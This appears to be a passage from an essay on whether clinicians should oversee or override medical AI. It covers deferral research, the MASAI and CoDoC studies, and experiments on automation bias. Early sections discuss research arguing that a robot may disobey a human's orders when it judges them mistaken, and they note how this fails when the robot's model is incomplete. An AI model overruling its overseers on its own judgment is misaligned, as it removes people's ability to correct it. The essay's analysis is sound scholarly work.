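Here *k* is the average rate at which her probability of allowing the action rises with its value, and *P* is the probability that she overrules the robot's best guess. The robot therefore has more reason to defer when it is very uncertain and when her choices reflect what is good for her, and less reason when it expects a large benefit or when she often overrules it for no good reason. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes this as a fine balance, because a robot that is too uncertain will ask so often that it becomes useless.

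The model probably underestimates the risk of human error in medicine. It assumes a noisily rational person, who makes mistakes mainly when little is at stake. With the noise parameter set to 1, for instance, she would allow an action worth −1 about 27% of the time, but an action worth −5 less than 1% of the time. A clinician with automation bias may approve a grave error as readily as a trivial one, because she responds to the machine's recommendation regardless of the stakes.

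Waiting also does no harm in the model. For a defibrillator, the delay itself could be fatal, and that harm has to be subtracted from the value of asking. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention as a further limitation that the human's decision is the robot's only source of information about what is good for her. A clinical device might get the same information from a blood test.

### Should a robot obey?

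COCIR's position is about devices that a clinician cannot command at all. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) describes a robot that a human can command but that need not comply. At each step the human orders an action. She knows her own preferences but sometimes gives an order that doesn't serve them. The robot estimates what she wants from her past orders, then takes the action that best fits the estimate, whether or not she ordered it.

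Milli and colleagues compare this robot with one that always obeys, and call the difference in average reward the autonomy advantage. They prove that if the robot has a correct model of the human and makes the best use of her orders, it never does worse on average than the obedient one. Always obeying is the best policy only if the human is perfectly rational. Over time, the robot with the correct model comes to follow her orders only when they are optimal. The more irrational she is, the larger its eventual advantage, but the longer it takes to reach that advantage, because her orders are weaker evidence of what she wants.

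How strongly this supports removing human control depends on whether the robot's model of the person's preferences is right. Milli and colleagues also simulated robots whose model left out some features that person cares about. These robots disobeyed more often than they should have, and some did worse than if they had simply obeyed. Robots whose model included extra, irrelevant features kept their advantage and erred towards obedience.

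Suppose that a patient refuses blood transfusions on religious grounds, and the software that plans treatment has no input feature for religious objections. When the physician rejects a plan that relies on transfusion, the software would treat her choice as a mistake and assign high confidence to overruling her. That confidence might be even higher if its other data were more complete.

Milli and colleagues suggest a way for a robot to detect that its model of human preferences is missing something. Suppose the robot estimates preferences by maximum likelihood, choosing those that make the human's orders most probable. It should then nearly always follow her first order, because some set of preferences will usually make that order the best choice. If the robot often finds that no preferences it can represent would explain a first order, its model is probably incomplete, and it should go back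 to obeying. In their simulations, the robot obeyed for ten orders while making this check. It did better than a robot without the check when features were missing from its model, and just as well when none were.

The check requires a human who gives the device orders, so a device that no clinician can override loses one way to detect that its model is incomplete. COCIR's periodic review could partly replace the check, but only for errors that show up in recorded outcomes.

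Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but should err on the side of obedience for now. Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines*, also think that a machine that always obeys may be unsafe. They add that machines are sometimes wrong too, so operators should not always accept a refusal.

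### Error rates outside the tests

The argument for removing the clinician has so far treated *e* as known, and this is its weakest point. In practice, a manufacturer measures *e* on a set of test cases, and the result holds only for patients and conditions like those. COCIR's own paper contains much of the evidence of this weakness.

COCIR explains that today's AI lacks common sense and has trouble going beyond its training examples. It gives the example of AlphaGo, which DeepMind trained on 5 million games of Go but which can't play on a rectangular board, although a human player would adapt easily. Similarly, radiology software may struggle with images from a type of scanner missing from its training data. COCIR proposes that manufacturers state such limits in the instructions for use. But then somebody has to notice when a patient falls outside them, and if no clinician looks at the case,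 the device has to do it.

Average error rates also hide differences between patients. COCIR notes that clinical studies of devices have historically included too few women, people from ethnic minorities and, to some extent, people over 65, and that no test can cover every combination of characteristics. Suppose that software is wrong in 0.5% of cases for 95% of patients and in 10.5% of cases for the remaining 5%, which gives an overall error rate of 1%. A clinician who corrects half of its errors but wrongly changes 1% of its correct outputs would raise the overall rate to about 1.5%, but she would cut the smaller group's rate from 10.5% to about 6.1%. If a hospital removed her because of the overall rate, the patients most at risk from the software's errors would lose that protection.

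Ordinary testing might not reveal this. If a test set includes 30 patients from some group and the software gets all 30 right, its true error rate for that group could still be as high as 9.5% (the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval). To be reasonably sure the rate was below the break-even point of 1.96%, the manufacturer would need to test the software on about 150 such patients without an error.

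Test conditions can matter even for a highly automated device. For the PCR test mentioned above, the FDA's summary describes 25 studies of mishandling and unsuitable conditions. Testers dropped the discs, loaded the wrong volume and varied the temperature, among other things. In most cases the test gave the expected result or its safeguards prevented a wrong one, but four conditions led to false positives or false negatives. The studies covered only problems the testers thought to look for, usually with five samples of each kind.

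Model drift can also raise the error rate after testing. COCIR treats a wrong prediction as normal if the device's overall accuracy stays within specification, and as a fault only if the device has drifted outside it, in which case the manufacturer might restore an earlier version of the algorithm. That is reasonable, but one wrong result does not show whether the device has drifted. Detecting drift takes many cases with known outcomes, and patients receive treatment in the meantime. A device's confidence is not a reliable warning either, since Cobbaert himself cautions against AI that is wrong and extremely confident.

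Defenders of removal can reply that nobody knows *c* and *r* outside the tested conditions either. A radiologist may be no better than the software with an unfamiliar scanner, and if she has come to rely on the software, she may not notice that anything is wrong. So uncertainty about *e* doesn't justify keeping her unless there is some reason to expect her to do better in the untested conditions, such as knowledge of the patient that the software lacks or a way to check its result independently.

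The case for removing the person is therefore stronger for PCR reading than for eye surgery. The laboratory can set most of the conditions in advance, run control samples, and often repeat a doubtful test. A surgeon can't repeat an operation on a damaged retina, and a robot that has performed well on several hundred eyes may still have to operate on one that differs from all of them.

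## The case for dividing cases between AI and clinician

AI and clinicians may do badly on different patients. Supporters of the third position therefore ask which cases, or which steps of a case, each should handle alone, rather than whether to keep the clinician in general.

### Role separation in radiology

Pranav Rajpurkar, who studies medical AI at Harvard, and Eric Topol, a cardiologist at Scripps Research, argued for dividing cases between AI and clinicians in an editorial in *Radiology*. The journal's publisher, the Radiological Society of North America, summarises the editorial in a press release, *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* (2025). Rajpurkar and Topol object to the usual arrangement, in which a radiologist reads a scan alongside the AI's suggestions. Rajpurkar says radiologists don't know when to trust the AI and when to trust themselves, so they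 ignore some good suggestions and follow some bad ones. He and Topol don't think complete automation is the best option either.

In an experiment with professional radiologists, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026, *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*) found that showing them AI predictions did not improve their performance on average. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own information, although two readings of the same image overlap. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless someone can correct these mistakes, it is best to give each case either to a human or to the AI, and rarely to a human with AI assistance. Rajpurkar is one of the paper's four authors, so the paper isn't independent support for his editorial.

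Rajpurkar and Topol describe three forms of role separation:

- AI first. The software prepares the clinical background from the patient's records, and the radiologist then interprets the scan.
- Clinician first. The radiologist reads the scan, and the software turns her findings into a structured report with recommendations for follow-up.
- Case allocation. The AI handles some cases alone, a radiologist handles others alone, and both work on the rest, depending on how complex and clear each case is.

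Under the AI-first and clinician-first models, a radiologist still interprets every scan. Only case allocation removes the radiologist from some cases. Carey, in *Informatics leaders propose AI model integration framework*, reports that Rajpurkar and Topol favour case allocation. Its variants include having the AI rule out normal cases and basing the number of human readers on the patient's risk. Carey also reports that they think software must get much better at handling clinical context before hospitals can widely adopt the AI-first model.

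A hospital could use more than one form. For example, RSNA describes a trauma centre that uses the AI-first model for chest X-rays overnight and the clinician-first model when it teaches residents. Rajpurkar and Topol want hospitals to test these arrangements in pilot programmes and publish the results. They also suggest an independent body to certify AI systems for clinical use, because a regulator such as the FDA does not normally assess how a system fits into a hospital's workflow.

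### How selective deferral works

Case allocation needs a rule for deciding who gets which case. Selective deferral usually works like this:

1. The software reads the scan and produces a confidence score, for example from 0 (certain that there is no disease) to 1 (certain that there is).
2. Before anyone uses the system on patients, its developers or the hospital run it on validation data, which are past cases with known outcomes that were not part of its training. They choose a threshold below which the software makes acceptably few mistakes.
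3. When a new patient's score is below the threshold, the software reports the scan as normal and no clinician looks at it.
4. When the score is above the threshold, the software refers the scan to a clinician.

Some designs add an upper threshold, above which the software automatically recalls the patient for more tests. *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Breast Imaging*, a review, describes a simulation of this design on past mammograms (X-rays of the breast). Radiologists read only the scans with scores between the two thresholds. Their workload fell by 62.6% and false positives fell by 25.1%, while sensitivity (the share of cancers found) was no worse than the radiologists' own.

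Choosing a threshold involves a trade-off between saving work and missing disease. Louis Lind Plesner and colleagues measured this trade-off on chest X-rays from 1,961 patients at four Danish hospitals, as described in another RSNA press release. About 63% of the X-rays showed something worth reporting. The table converts their results to rates per 1,000 X-rays.

| Sensitivity of the software | Normal X-rays it clears | Abnormal X-rays it wrongly clears |
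|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 91 | 1 |
| 99.0% | 175 | 6 |
| 98.0% | 196 | 13 |

Lowering the software's sensitivity from 99.9% to 99.0% nearly doubles the number of normal X-rays that nobody has to read. Lowering it again to 98.0% adds only 21 more, and the software calls another 6 or 7 abnormal X-rays normal. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the missed findings are. When Plesner and colleagues set the software to miss as many abnormal X-rays as the radiologists' reports had missed, it made critical misses on 2.2% of the abnormal X-rays, compared with 1.1% for the reports.

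### A worked example

In this invented example, a hospital has 1,000 cases, 700 easy and 300 hard. The AI is wrong on 0.5% of the easy cases and 10% of the hard ones. The clinician is wrong on 4% of the easy cases, perhaps because she is tired or bored, and on 5% of the hard ones.

| Who decides | Errors on 700 easy cases | Errors on 300 hard cases | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 3.5 | 30 | 33.5 |
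| Clinician alone | 28 | 15 | 43 |
| AI decides easy cases, clinician decides hard ones | 3.5 | 15 | 18.5 |

If the clinician reads only the hard cases and the AI reads the rest, total errors fall to 18.5, a little over half as many as the AI would make alone. The clinician also reads 300 cases instead of 1,000. A hospital that compared only their overall error totals would remove her, because she makes more errors than the AI across all cases.

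Dividing cases helps only if the clinician is better than the AI at some identifiable group of cases. If the AI were wrong on only 4% of the hard cases, it would make 15.5 errors working alone, and dividing the cases would make the results worse. The example also assumes that the hospital can perfectly tell easy cases from hard ones, which it can't.

### Modelling the clinician's accuracy too

A plain threshold depends only on the AI's confidence. This can send the wrong cases to the clinician, because a scan that is difficult for the AI may be even harder for her. A team mostly from Google and DeepMind developed CoDoC, a system that also estimates the clinician's accuracy. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues describe it in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (2022), a preprint of a paper that *Nature Medicine* published in 2023.

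CoDoC learns from past cases to estimate, at each AI confidence score, whether patients would do better with the AI's answer or the clinician's. For each past case, it needs only the AI's confidence score, the clinician's opinion and the true diagnosis. Because it does not use the images or alter the diagnostic AI, a hospital could add it to a commercial product whose workings are secret.

Suppose that the AI would call a scan with score *z* normal. CoDoC should then defer to the clinician if

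*λa*(*z*) > (1 − *λ*)*b*(*z*)

where *a*(*z*) is the share of ill patients who have that score and whom the clinician would catch, *b*(*z*) is the share of healthy patients who have that score and whom she would wrongly flag, and *λ* is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much catching disease matters compared with avoiding false alarms. If the AI would call the scan abnormal, the comparison is between the false alarms she would cancel and the ill patients she would dismiss. This is the earlier condition for a useful override, applied to one confidence score at a time instead of to all cases together.

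An older method also takes the clinician into account, by choosing the thresholds that give the best combined results on past cases. With few cases, many thresholds look equally good, so CoDoC smooths its estimates across neighbouring scores. Dvijotham and colleagues found almost no difference between the two methods on large datasets, but CoDoC did better on an American dataset that had only 26 cancers to learn from. Its added complexity therefore probably matters most to hospitals with little data.

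They also tested CoDoC on the mammograms of 25,856 women from two English screening centres. In Britain two readers normally look at each mammogram, and a third may settle disagreements. CoDoC deferred to that whole process when necessary and matched its cancer detection with about a third of the human reads (0.7 per woman instead of 2.1). The paper's headline figure is a 25% cut in false positives. However, the preprint reports that specificity (the share of healthy women correctly cleared) rose from 96.1% to 96.9%, which works out at a cut closer to 20%.

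For tuberculosis, Dvijotham and colleagues used CoDoC to combine radiologists' readings of chest X-rays from Dhaka with five commercial AI systems. CoDoC improved on three of the systems, but the other two were already much better than the radiologists. To test whether any rule based on confidence could have helped with those two, the team gave CoDoC an unfair advantage by training it on the test cases themselves and allowing up to ten separate deferral ranges, but it still gained almost nothing. A hospital can run the same check before dividing its cases to see whether there is anything to gain.

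In *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare* (2023), Dvijotham and Cemgil call this research "purely theoretical", since it was all simulated on historical data and nobody tried the system in a clinic. The clinicians' opinions came from their ordinary work, so the study couldn't show how they would perform if they saw only the deferred cases.

### MASAI: fewer readers for low-risk scans

The best trial evidence comes from MASAI, a randomised trial of 105,934 women in Sweden's national breast screening programme. The final results are in Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other group, AI scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist then read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, according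 to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*.

Radiologists read every mammogram in MASAI, and the AI never cleared a woman by itself. The trial tested whether AI can be used to decide how many radiologists should read each scan.

Lund University, which ran the trial, reports in *AI support in breast cancer screening* that with AI support, radiologists' reading workload fell by 44% and screening found 29% more cancers. The review *Augmentation or erosion* describes an earlier safety analysis of the first 80,033 women, in which radiologists found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.1 without it. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

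Some of the extra cancers found at screening might never have harmed anyone, so the final analysis looked at interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next screening is due, or within two years of a woman's last screening. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without it, according to HealthDay (2026). With about 53,000 women in each group, that is roughly 82 cancers against 93, a difference that could easily be chance. Gommers and colleagues designed the trial to show that AI support was no worse, though several news reports call the result a 12% reduction.

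Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI support and 73.8% with standard reading, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups, according to the medical reference service epocrates. AusDoc reports that large interval cancers were 21% less common with AI support, and that interval cancers outside the luminal A subtype, which tends to be the least aggressive, were 27% less common.

It's hard to say how much of this came from dividing the work, because the radiologists in the AI group also had the software's help as they read. That help may explain most of the extra cancers found. MASAI does show that a programme can drop the second reader for most women without finding fewer cancers, as long as it keeps the first.

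Dropping the first reader as well would be a bigger step. *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway*, a study of past mammograms, gives some idea of the risk. It grouped 949 cancers that radiologists had found at screening by the score an AI system gave them, also from 1 to 10. If the AI had cleared every mammogram with a score of 9 or less, the programme would have missed 69 of these cancers, or about 7%. If it had cleared only those with scores of 1 to 5, the programme would have missed 15, and radiologists would have been spared more than half of the mammograms from women without cancer. Clearing only those with a score of 1 would have missed 3.

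Another 23 women with a score of 1 later developed interval cancers, which count less against AI clearance because the radiologists had missed them too.

### AI clearing normal scans by itself

A prospective study in Córdoba, Spain, by Esperanza Elías-Cabot and colleagues gave AI a larger role in screening 31,301 women between 2022 and 2024. According to *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*, a news report by Allegretto, the software labelled low-risk mammograms as normal with no human reading, and two radiologists read the rest with AI support. The women's mammograms also went through ordinary double reading in parallel, so women whom the software cleared still had that protection.

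Under the AI strategy, the radiologists' workload fell by 63.6%. Cancers found rose from 6.3 to 7.3 per 1,000 women, but the share of women recalled for more tests also rose, from 4.8% to 5.5%, or about seven more recalls for each extra cancer found.

The additional cancers must have come from the mammograms that people read with AI support, because the software can't find a cancer in a mammogram it classifies as normal. This gain was large enough to outweigh any cancers the software wrongly cleared, so the higher total does not show that the clearance itself was harmless. The results for tomosynthesis, a three-dimensional kind of mammography, are more informative. Workload fell by 65.5%, while cancer detection and recalls stayed about the same.

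Elías-Cabot and colleagues think the approach is feasible, but Radiology Business' *Autonomous AI reduces radiologists' breast cancer screening workload in real-world setting* quotes them as saying that if a large share of scans gets no radiologist review, a programme needs automated checks of image quality and continuous surveillance of the AI's performance. The systematic review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, which covers work published up to 2025, is more sceptical. It supports using AI as a second reader and to save work, but concludes that there isn't yet evidence to let it replace the radiologist. One study that kept ordinary double reading as a safety net probably doesn't change that conclusion.

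### When the AI is confident and wrong

Selective deferral catches errors only in cases where the AI's confidence is low. If its confidence scores are miscalibrated so that it is right less often than they imply, it will keep some cases it should have passed to a clinician.

In the invented example, the AI made 30 errors on the 300 hard cases, all of which went to the clinician. Suppose instead that the AI is confident about 20 of the hard cases it gets wrong, so those cases stay with the AI. The clinician reads the other 280 hard cases and gets 14 wrong. Adding the 20 AI errors, the clinician's 14 and the 3.5 errors on easy cases gives 37.5, which is more than the AI would have made alone. Dividing the cases stops reducing errors once the AI is confident about 16 or more of its 30 errors on hard cases.

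Some miscalibration is easy to fix. If the scores are all too high by a similar amount, the hospital can raise the threshold. But no threshold will help if the wrong answers have the same scores as the right ones.

The AI can also be overconfident because it lacks a relevant fact, such as a lump the woman has found. Agarwal and colleagues found that background information of this kind improved radiologists' performance, whereas the AI's predictions did not. It would be sensible to send patients with such warning signs to a clinician whatever the AI's score.

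### Different patients

A threshold that is safe at one hospital may not be safe at another. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports an average accuracy of 0.89, measured as the area under the curve, for AI reading mammograms by itself, but predicts a range of 0.73 to 0.96 for a new setting. Neither study design nor publication year explains the spread. The review therefore recommends that each programme validate the AI on its own patients.

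In the invented example, a new type of scanner might raise the AI's error rate on easy cases from 0.5% to 5%. Dividing the cases would then produce 50 errors, more than the 43 the clinician would make alone. A change in the mix of patients does less damage. If 600 of the 1,000 cases were hard instead of 300, dividing them would still be the best option, though the clinician would have twice as many cases to read.

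Dvijotham and colleagues tested CoDoC at an American screening centre, using an AI that had never trained on the centre's patients. The AI did noticeably worse there, but after they retrained the deferral rule on local cases, the combination of AI and radiologists outperformed either alone. In Britain, CoDoC had no information about age but still deferred more often for women over 70, for whom the AI raised more false alarms than the readers did.

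To retrain the rule, a hospital needs cases with known outcomes and a clinician's opinion. But once the AI starts clearing scans alone, the hospital stops collecting opinions on those scans, and it learns of a missed cancer only if the patient comes back. It can avoid this by having clinicians read a random sample of the scans the AI would have cleared.

### Clinicians who see only hard cases

If the AI removes most of the normal scans, the scans left for radiologists contain a higher proportion of disease. In Córdoba, the AI strategy found cancer in about 1 in 140 women, but radiologists read only about a third of the mammograms, so the rate among the ones they read was roughly 1 in 50. Radiologists who expect more cancer may find more of it, but they may also begin to see it in healthy women. Trainees would also have fewer normal scans to learn from, and radiologists learn what normal looks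 like by seeing thousands of them.

It is unclear whether this happens in practice. The rise in recalls at Córdoba is consistent with it, but the AI's suggestions could equally explain the rise, and recalls did not rise with tomosynthesis. The hospital's radiologists presumably also kept seeing normal scans, because ordinary double reading continued.

In the invented example, the clinician's error rate on hard cases could double, from 5% to 10%, before the hospital would do as well with the AI alone. Mixing some easy cases back into her work might help her keep her sense of what is normal. If the hospital sent her 70 of the 700 easy cases, chosen at random, and used her answers, it would expect about 2.5 more errors, for a total of 21. Those 70 cases could also be the random sample for checking the AI.

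## Do clinicians make AI decisions better or worse?

Whether clinicians should be able to override an AI system depends partly on how many of its errors they correct and how many of its correct outputs they change to wrong ones. To measure this, researchers have to test the AI alone, clinicians alone, and clinicians who can see the AI's output, all on the same cases. Many studies don't test the AI alone, so although they can show whether the software helps clinicians, they can't show whether clinicians make its decisions better or worse.

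The systematic review *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer* pooled 23 studies of clinicians reading scans. Without AI, their sensitivity was 66% and their specificity was 82%. With AI, these were 79% and 87%, but the overall gain in accuracy was not statistically significant. Even if the gain is real, the AI alone might have been more accurate than the clinicians using it.

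### Combinations compared with the better of the two

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, collected 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that tested humans alone, AI alone, and the two together. They compared each combination with whichever of the two did better alone. They measured the difference using Hedges' *g*, which is the difference between two average scores divided by the spread of individual scores. By convention, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 a medium one.

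On average, humans and AI together did slightly worse than the better performer alone, the AI or sometimes the human (*g* = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). They did much better than humans alone (*g* = 0.64).

It mattered a great deal who was better to begin with. When humans alone outperformed the AI, adding the AI improved on both (*g* = 0.46). When the AI alone outperformed the humans, adding the humans made its results worse (*g* = −0.54). One team ran the same kind of experiment on different tasks, with an AI that was right 73% of the time in each:

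| Task | Human alone | AI alone | Human with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust the AI. This fits Green's doubts about asking staff to check an algorithm that predicts better than they do.

The meta-analysis is weaker evidence about medicine than about people in general. Some experiments used doctors, but others used students or online workers, and the results varied widely. Comparing each combination with the better of the human's and the AI's separate scores also makes the combination look slightly worse, because in a small experiment the higher score is partly luck. In more than 95% of the combinations, the human made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Only three experiments divided the task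 between the human and the AI in advance, and their average gain could have been due to chance.

Two popular remedies made no significant difference: showing people how confident the AI was, and explaining its output.

### Physicians with language models

The experiments in that meta-analysis mostly predate medical use of large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) describes a randomised trial of 50 American physicians, run at the end of 2023. Each physician had an hour to work through up to six vignettes (written summaries of a patient's case). All of them could use their usual reference works and websites, and half could also use OpenAI's GPT-4. Graders who did not know which physicians had GPT-4 scored both the reasoning and the final diagnosis.

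Physicians' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. The adjusted difference of 2 percentage points (confidence interval −4 to 8) could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92% when a researcher wrote a careful prompt and ran it three times on each case. The physicians therefore gained little or nothing from access to a tool that scored much higher than they did.

Goh and colleagues suspect that the physicians didn't know how to prompt GPT-4 well. The review *Augmentation or erosion* points out that the trial didn't test this explanation or the alternatives, such as physicians dismissing suggestions that contradicted their first impression.

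In later trials, physicians scored higher with AI than without it. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, 92 physicians decided what to do next for the patients in five vignettes. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* reports that those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher but took about two minutes longer per case. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett and colleagues built a version of GPT-4 designed to collaborate on a diagnosis. Physicians who saw its opinion before forming their own scored 9.9 points higher than physicians with conventional resources, and those who saw it afterwards scored 6.8 points higher. But according to *AI Consilium* (2026), which reviews these trials, physicians with GPT-4 did not reliably outperform the AI alone in either trial.

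Physicians given a newer model still scored below AI working alone in *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026). The study used 100 cases based on questions that family doctors and other generalists had sent to specialists. It randomised the order in which 101 American generalists worked with conventional resources only, with GPT-5.4, or with any tool they liked. Access to AI improved the physicians' plans, but not to the level of the leading models. Some physicians with access hardly used it. Those who used the supplied chatbot averaged 1.8 rounds of messages per case, which is closer to looking something up than to a discussion.

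Goh and colleagues' trial therefore no longer seems to be good evidence that language models don't help physicians. The finding that has held up better is that physicians using a strong model tend to do worse than the model alone, at least on written cases. They can lose the model's advantage by accepting its wrong answers or rejecting its right ones.

### Accepting wrong outputs

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023), 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each image came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed an AI system had produced, but the researchers had chosen the suggestions and made 12 of them wrong. *Augmentation or erosion* also discusses this experiment.

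Radiologists at every level of experience gave the right rating about 80% of the time when the AI's suggestion was correct. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and 46% among very experienced ones.

A smaller experiment found a clearer benefit from experience. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers checked 20 brain scans for aneurysms (bulges in an artery), once with AI and once without. On scans where the AI had wrongly marked an aneurysm, the inexperienced readers rated the scan as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. The very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both with and without AI. Each group had too few readers to conclude that senior radiologists are immune to this effect, and the results of Dratsch and colleagues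 suggest that they are not.

Wrong advice can also make clinicians perform worse than they would with no advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulation with 223 healthcare professionals in which incorrect AI recommendations lowered diagnostic accuracy to well below its baseline. The same review reports that people defer more when an output is harder to check, so automation bias may be worst in cases where a second opinion would be most useful.

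Training does not seem to be enough to protect clinicians from bad AI advice. Qazi and colleagues (2025) randomised 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed an AI literacy course. One group saw sound advice from ChatGPT, and the other saw advice with errors deliberately planted in three of six vignettes. Average diagnostic accuracy was about 85% with the sound advice and 73% with the flawed advice. In a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues, which *AI Consilium* summarises, systematically biased AI recommendations also made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations of the AI's reasoning didn't prevent this.

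Many medical chatbots now cite their sources so that doctors can check the answers. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested what doctors do with such citations. They built an assistant called CORA, which searches guidelines and a textbook before answering, and gave each of 46 physicians 16 multiple-choice questions about skin disease. Each physician first answered alone, then saw CORA's answer with the passages it cited, judged whether each passage supported that answer, and kept or changed their own.

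In 48 cases, the physician started with the right answer and CORA gave a wrong one. She kept her answer in 23 of the 25 cases where she thought none of the cited passages supported CORA, but in only 8 of the 23 where she thought at least one did. A wrong answer cannot have real support, so the passages she thought supported CORA must have looked more relevant than they were. For instance, a passage may be about the right disease but not contain the fact that settles the question.

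These numbers are small, and Chanda and colleagues did not assign good and bad citations at random. A physician who was already unsure of her answer may have been more likely both to think the citations supported CORA's answer and to switch to it. Still, the result casts doubt on the common assumption that showing sources is itself a safeguard.

The harm from automation bias also depends on how often the AI is wrong. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised crossover trial in which pathologists made 5,264 observations with AI assistance. The AI's prediction was wrong in 120 of them. Accuracy fell after AI assistance in 32 observations, and in 12 of these the researchers attributed the loss to the pathologist adopting a wrong prediction. Those 12 were 0.2% of all observations and 10% of those in which the AI was wrong.

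### Rejecting correct outputs

A clinician who distrusts the AI will avoid some of its errors but also reject some of its good advice. The radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment tended to distrust it. In the 2023 version, about 180 professional radiologists read chest X-rays from 324 past cases, sometimes with the AI's predictions and sometimes without, and estimated the probability that each patient had a given abnormality. These estimates let the researchers compare how far each radiologist moved towards the AI's prediction with how far she should have moved.

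In simplified form, the comparison works like this. Suppose that she has looked at the image and puts the odds of disease at *O*. The AI's output is *L* times as likely in a patient with the disease as in one without it, given what she has already seen. Her new odds should be *O* × *L*. If she gives the AI a weight *w*, they will be

*O* × *L*<sup>*w*</sup>

and the correct weight is 1. For example, a radiologist who thinks there is a 20% chance of disease has odds of 0.25. If *L* is 9, her odds should rise to 2.25, a probability of 69%. With a weight of only ½, they rise to 0.75, or 43%, and she may decide not to report the finding.

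Agarwal and colleagues call this underweighting automation neglect. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) re-analysed their data and found it too. The radiologists also mistakenly treated the AI as independent of their own reading, which on its own would lead them to give it too much weight. If the AI has mostly reacted to a shadow the radiologist has already noticed, the correct *L* might be 3 instead of 9, and a radiologist who uses 9 counts the shadow twice.

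The two mistakes may cancel out for some patients, but not in general. A radiologist who makes both mistakes adjusts her assessment too little when the AI's prediction adds new information, and may adjust it too much when the prediction only reflects what she already knew. In the experiment, confident AI predictions improved the radiologists' performance and uncertain ones worsened it, so there was no gain on average.

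With a chatbot, rejection can be less visible, because a physician may just leave a suggestion out. Wu and colleagues reviewed the conversations and found that physicians had left many of GPT-5.4's appropriate recommendations out of their plans. If the physicians had added every recommendation it made to their own plans, they would have scored higher than they did and higher than GPT-5.4 did in those conversations. The physicians had evidently thought of things that the AI had missed.

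That gain comes partly from the scoring, which penalises omissions. Many of the omissions were of patient advice or follow-up, which a physician may take for granted and not write down. But leaving out an important test can do serious harm, and omissions accounted for more than 80% of the AI systems' severe errors in the same study.

Researchers can rarely observe overrides in ordinary practice. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) tracked nearly 400 radiologists as their hospital system introduced software for detecting pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. Across more than 100,000 scans, the radiologists agreed with 84% of the software's positive findings and 97% of its negative ones. The share of positive findings they rejected fell from 30% at first to 12% by the second year. It also varied among radiologists, from half to almost none.

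That fall is hard to interpret, because the radiologists may have learned to recognise correct alarms or may have stopped checking. Patient mortality did not change, but it is only a rough measure of diagnostic accuracy. Telling good overrides from bad ones requires finding out whether the clinician or the AI was right in each case.

### Estimating the two rates

Chanda and colleagues report enough detail to estimate how often physicians correct the AI and how often they spoil its answers. Their 46 physicians made 736 decisions. By subtraction from the published counts, the final answers were as follows:

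| Physician's final answer | CORA right | CORA wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 577 | 31 |
| Wrong | 67 | 61 |

The physicians corrected 31 of CORA's 92 errors (34%) but ended up with a wrong answer in 67 of the 644 cases that CORA got right (10%). CORA alone would have made 92 errors, the physicians with CORA made 128, and the physicians alone made 215.

In this study, CORA raised the physicians' accuracy from 71% to 83%, but their decisions with its help were still less accurate than those of CORA alone (87.5%).

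With these rates, the earlier break-even formula implies that the physicians would have improved on an AI that was wrong in more than about 24% of cases, but CORA was wrong in only 12.5%. The same formula can be applied to the radiologists that Dratsch and colleagues tested, using how often their ratings were right when the suggestion was correct and when it was wrong.

| Readers | AI errors corrected | Correct outputs spoiled | AI error rate above which they help |
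|---|---|---|---|
| Chanda and colleagues' physicians | 34% | 10% | 24% |
| Very experienced radiologists | 46% | 18% | 28% |
| Moderately experienced radiologists | 25% | 19% | 43% |
| Inexperienced radiologists | 20% | 20% | 51% |

On these figures, clinicians with the final say would worsen the results of any AI that is right more than about 76% of the time. That is too pessimistic as a general rule. A multiple-choice question has one right answer, but neighbouring BI-RADS ratings can differ very little, so many of the errors clinicians introduced in those ratings may have been trivial. The calculation also treats every error as equally serious. The rates at which clinicians correct and introduce errors probably depend on the AI's accuracy too, since a clinician who expects one error in four will check more carefully than one who expects one in a hundred.

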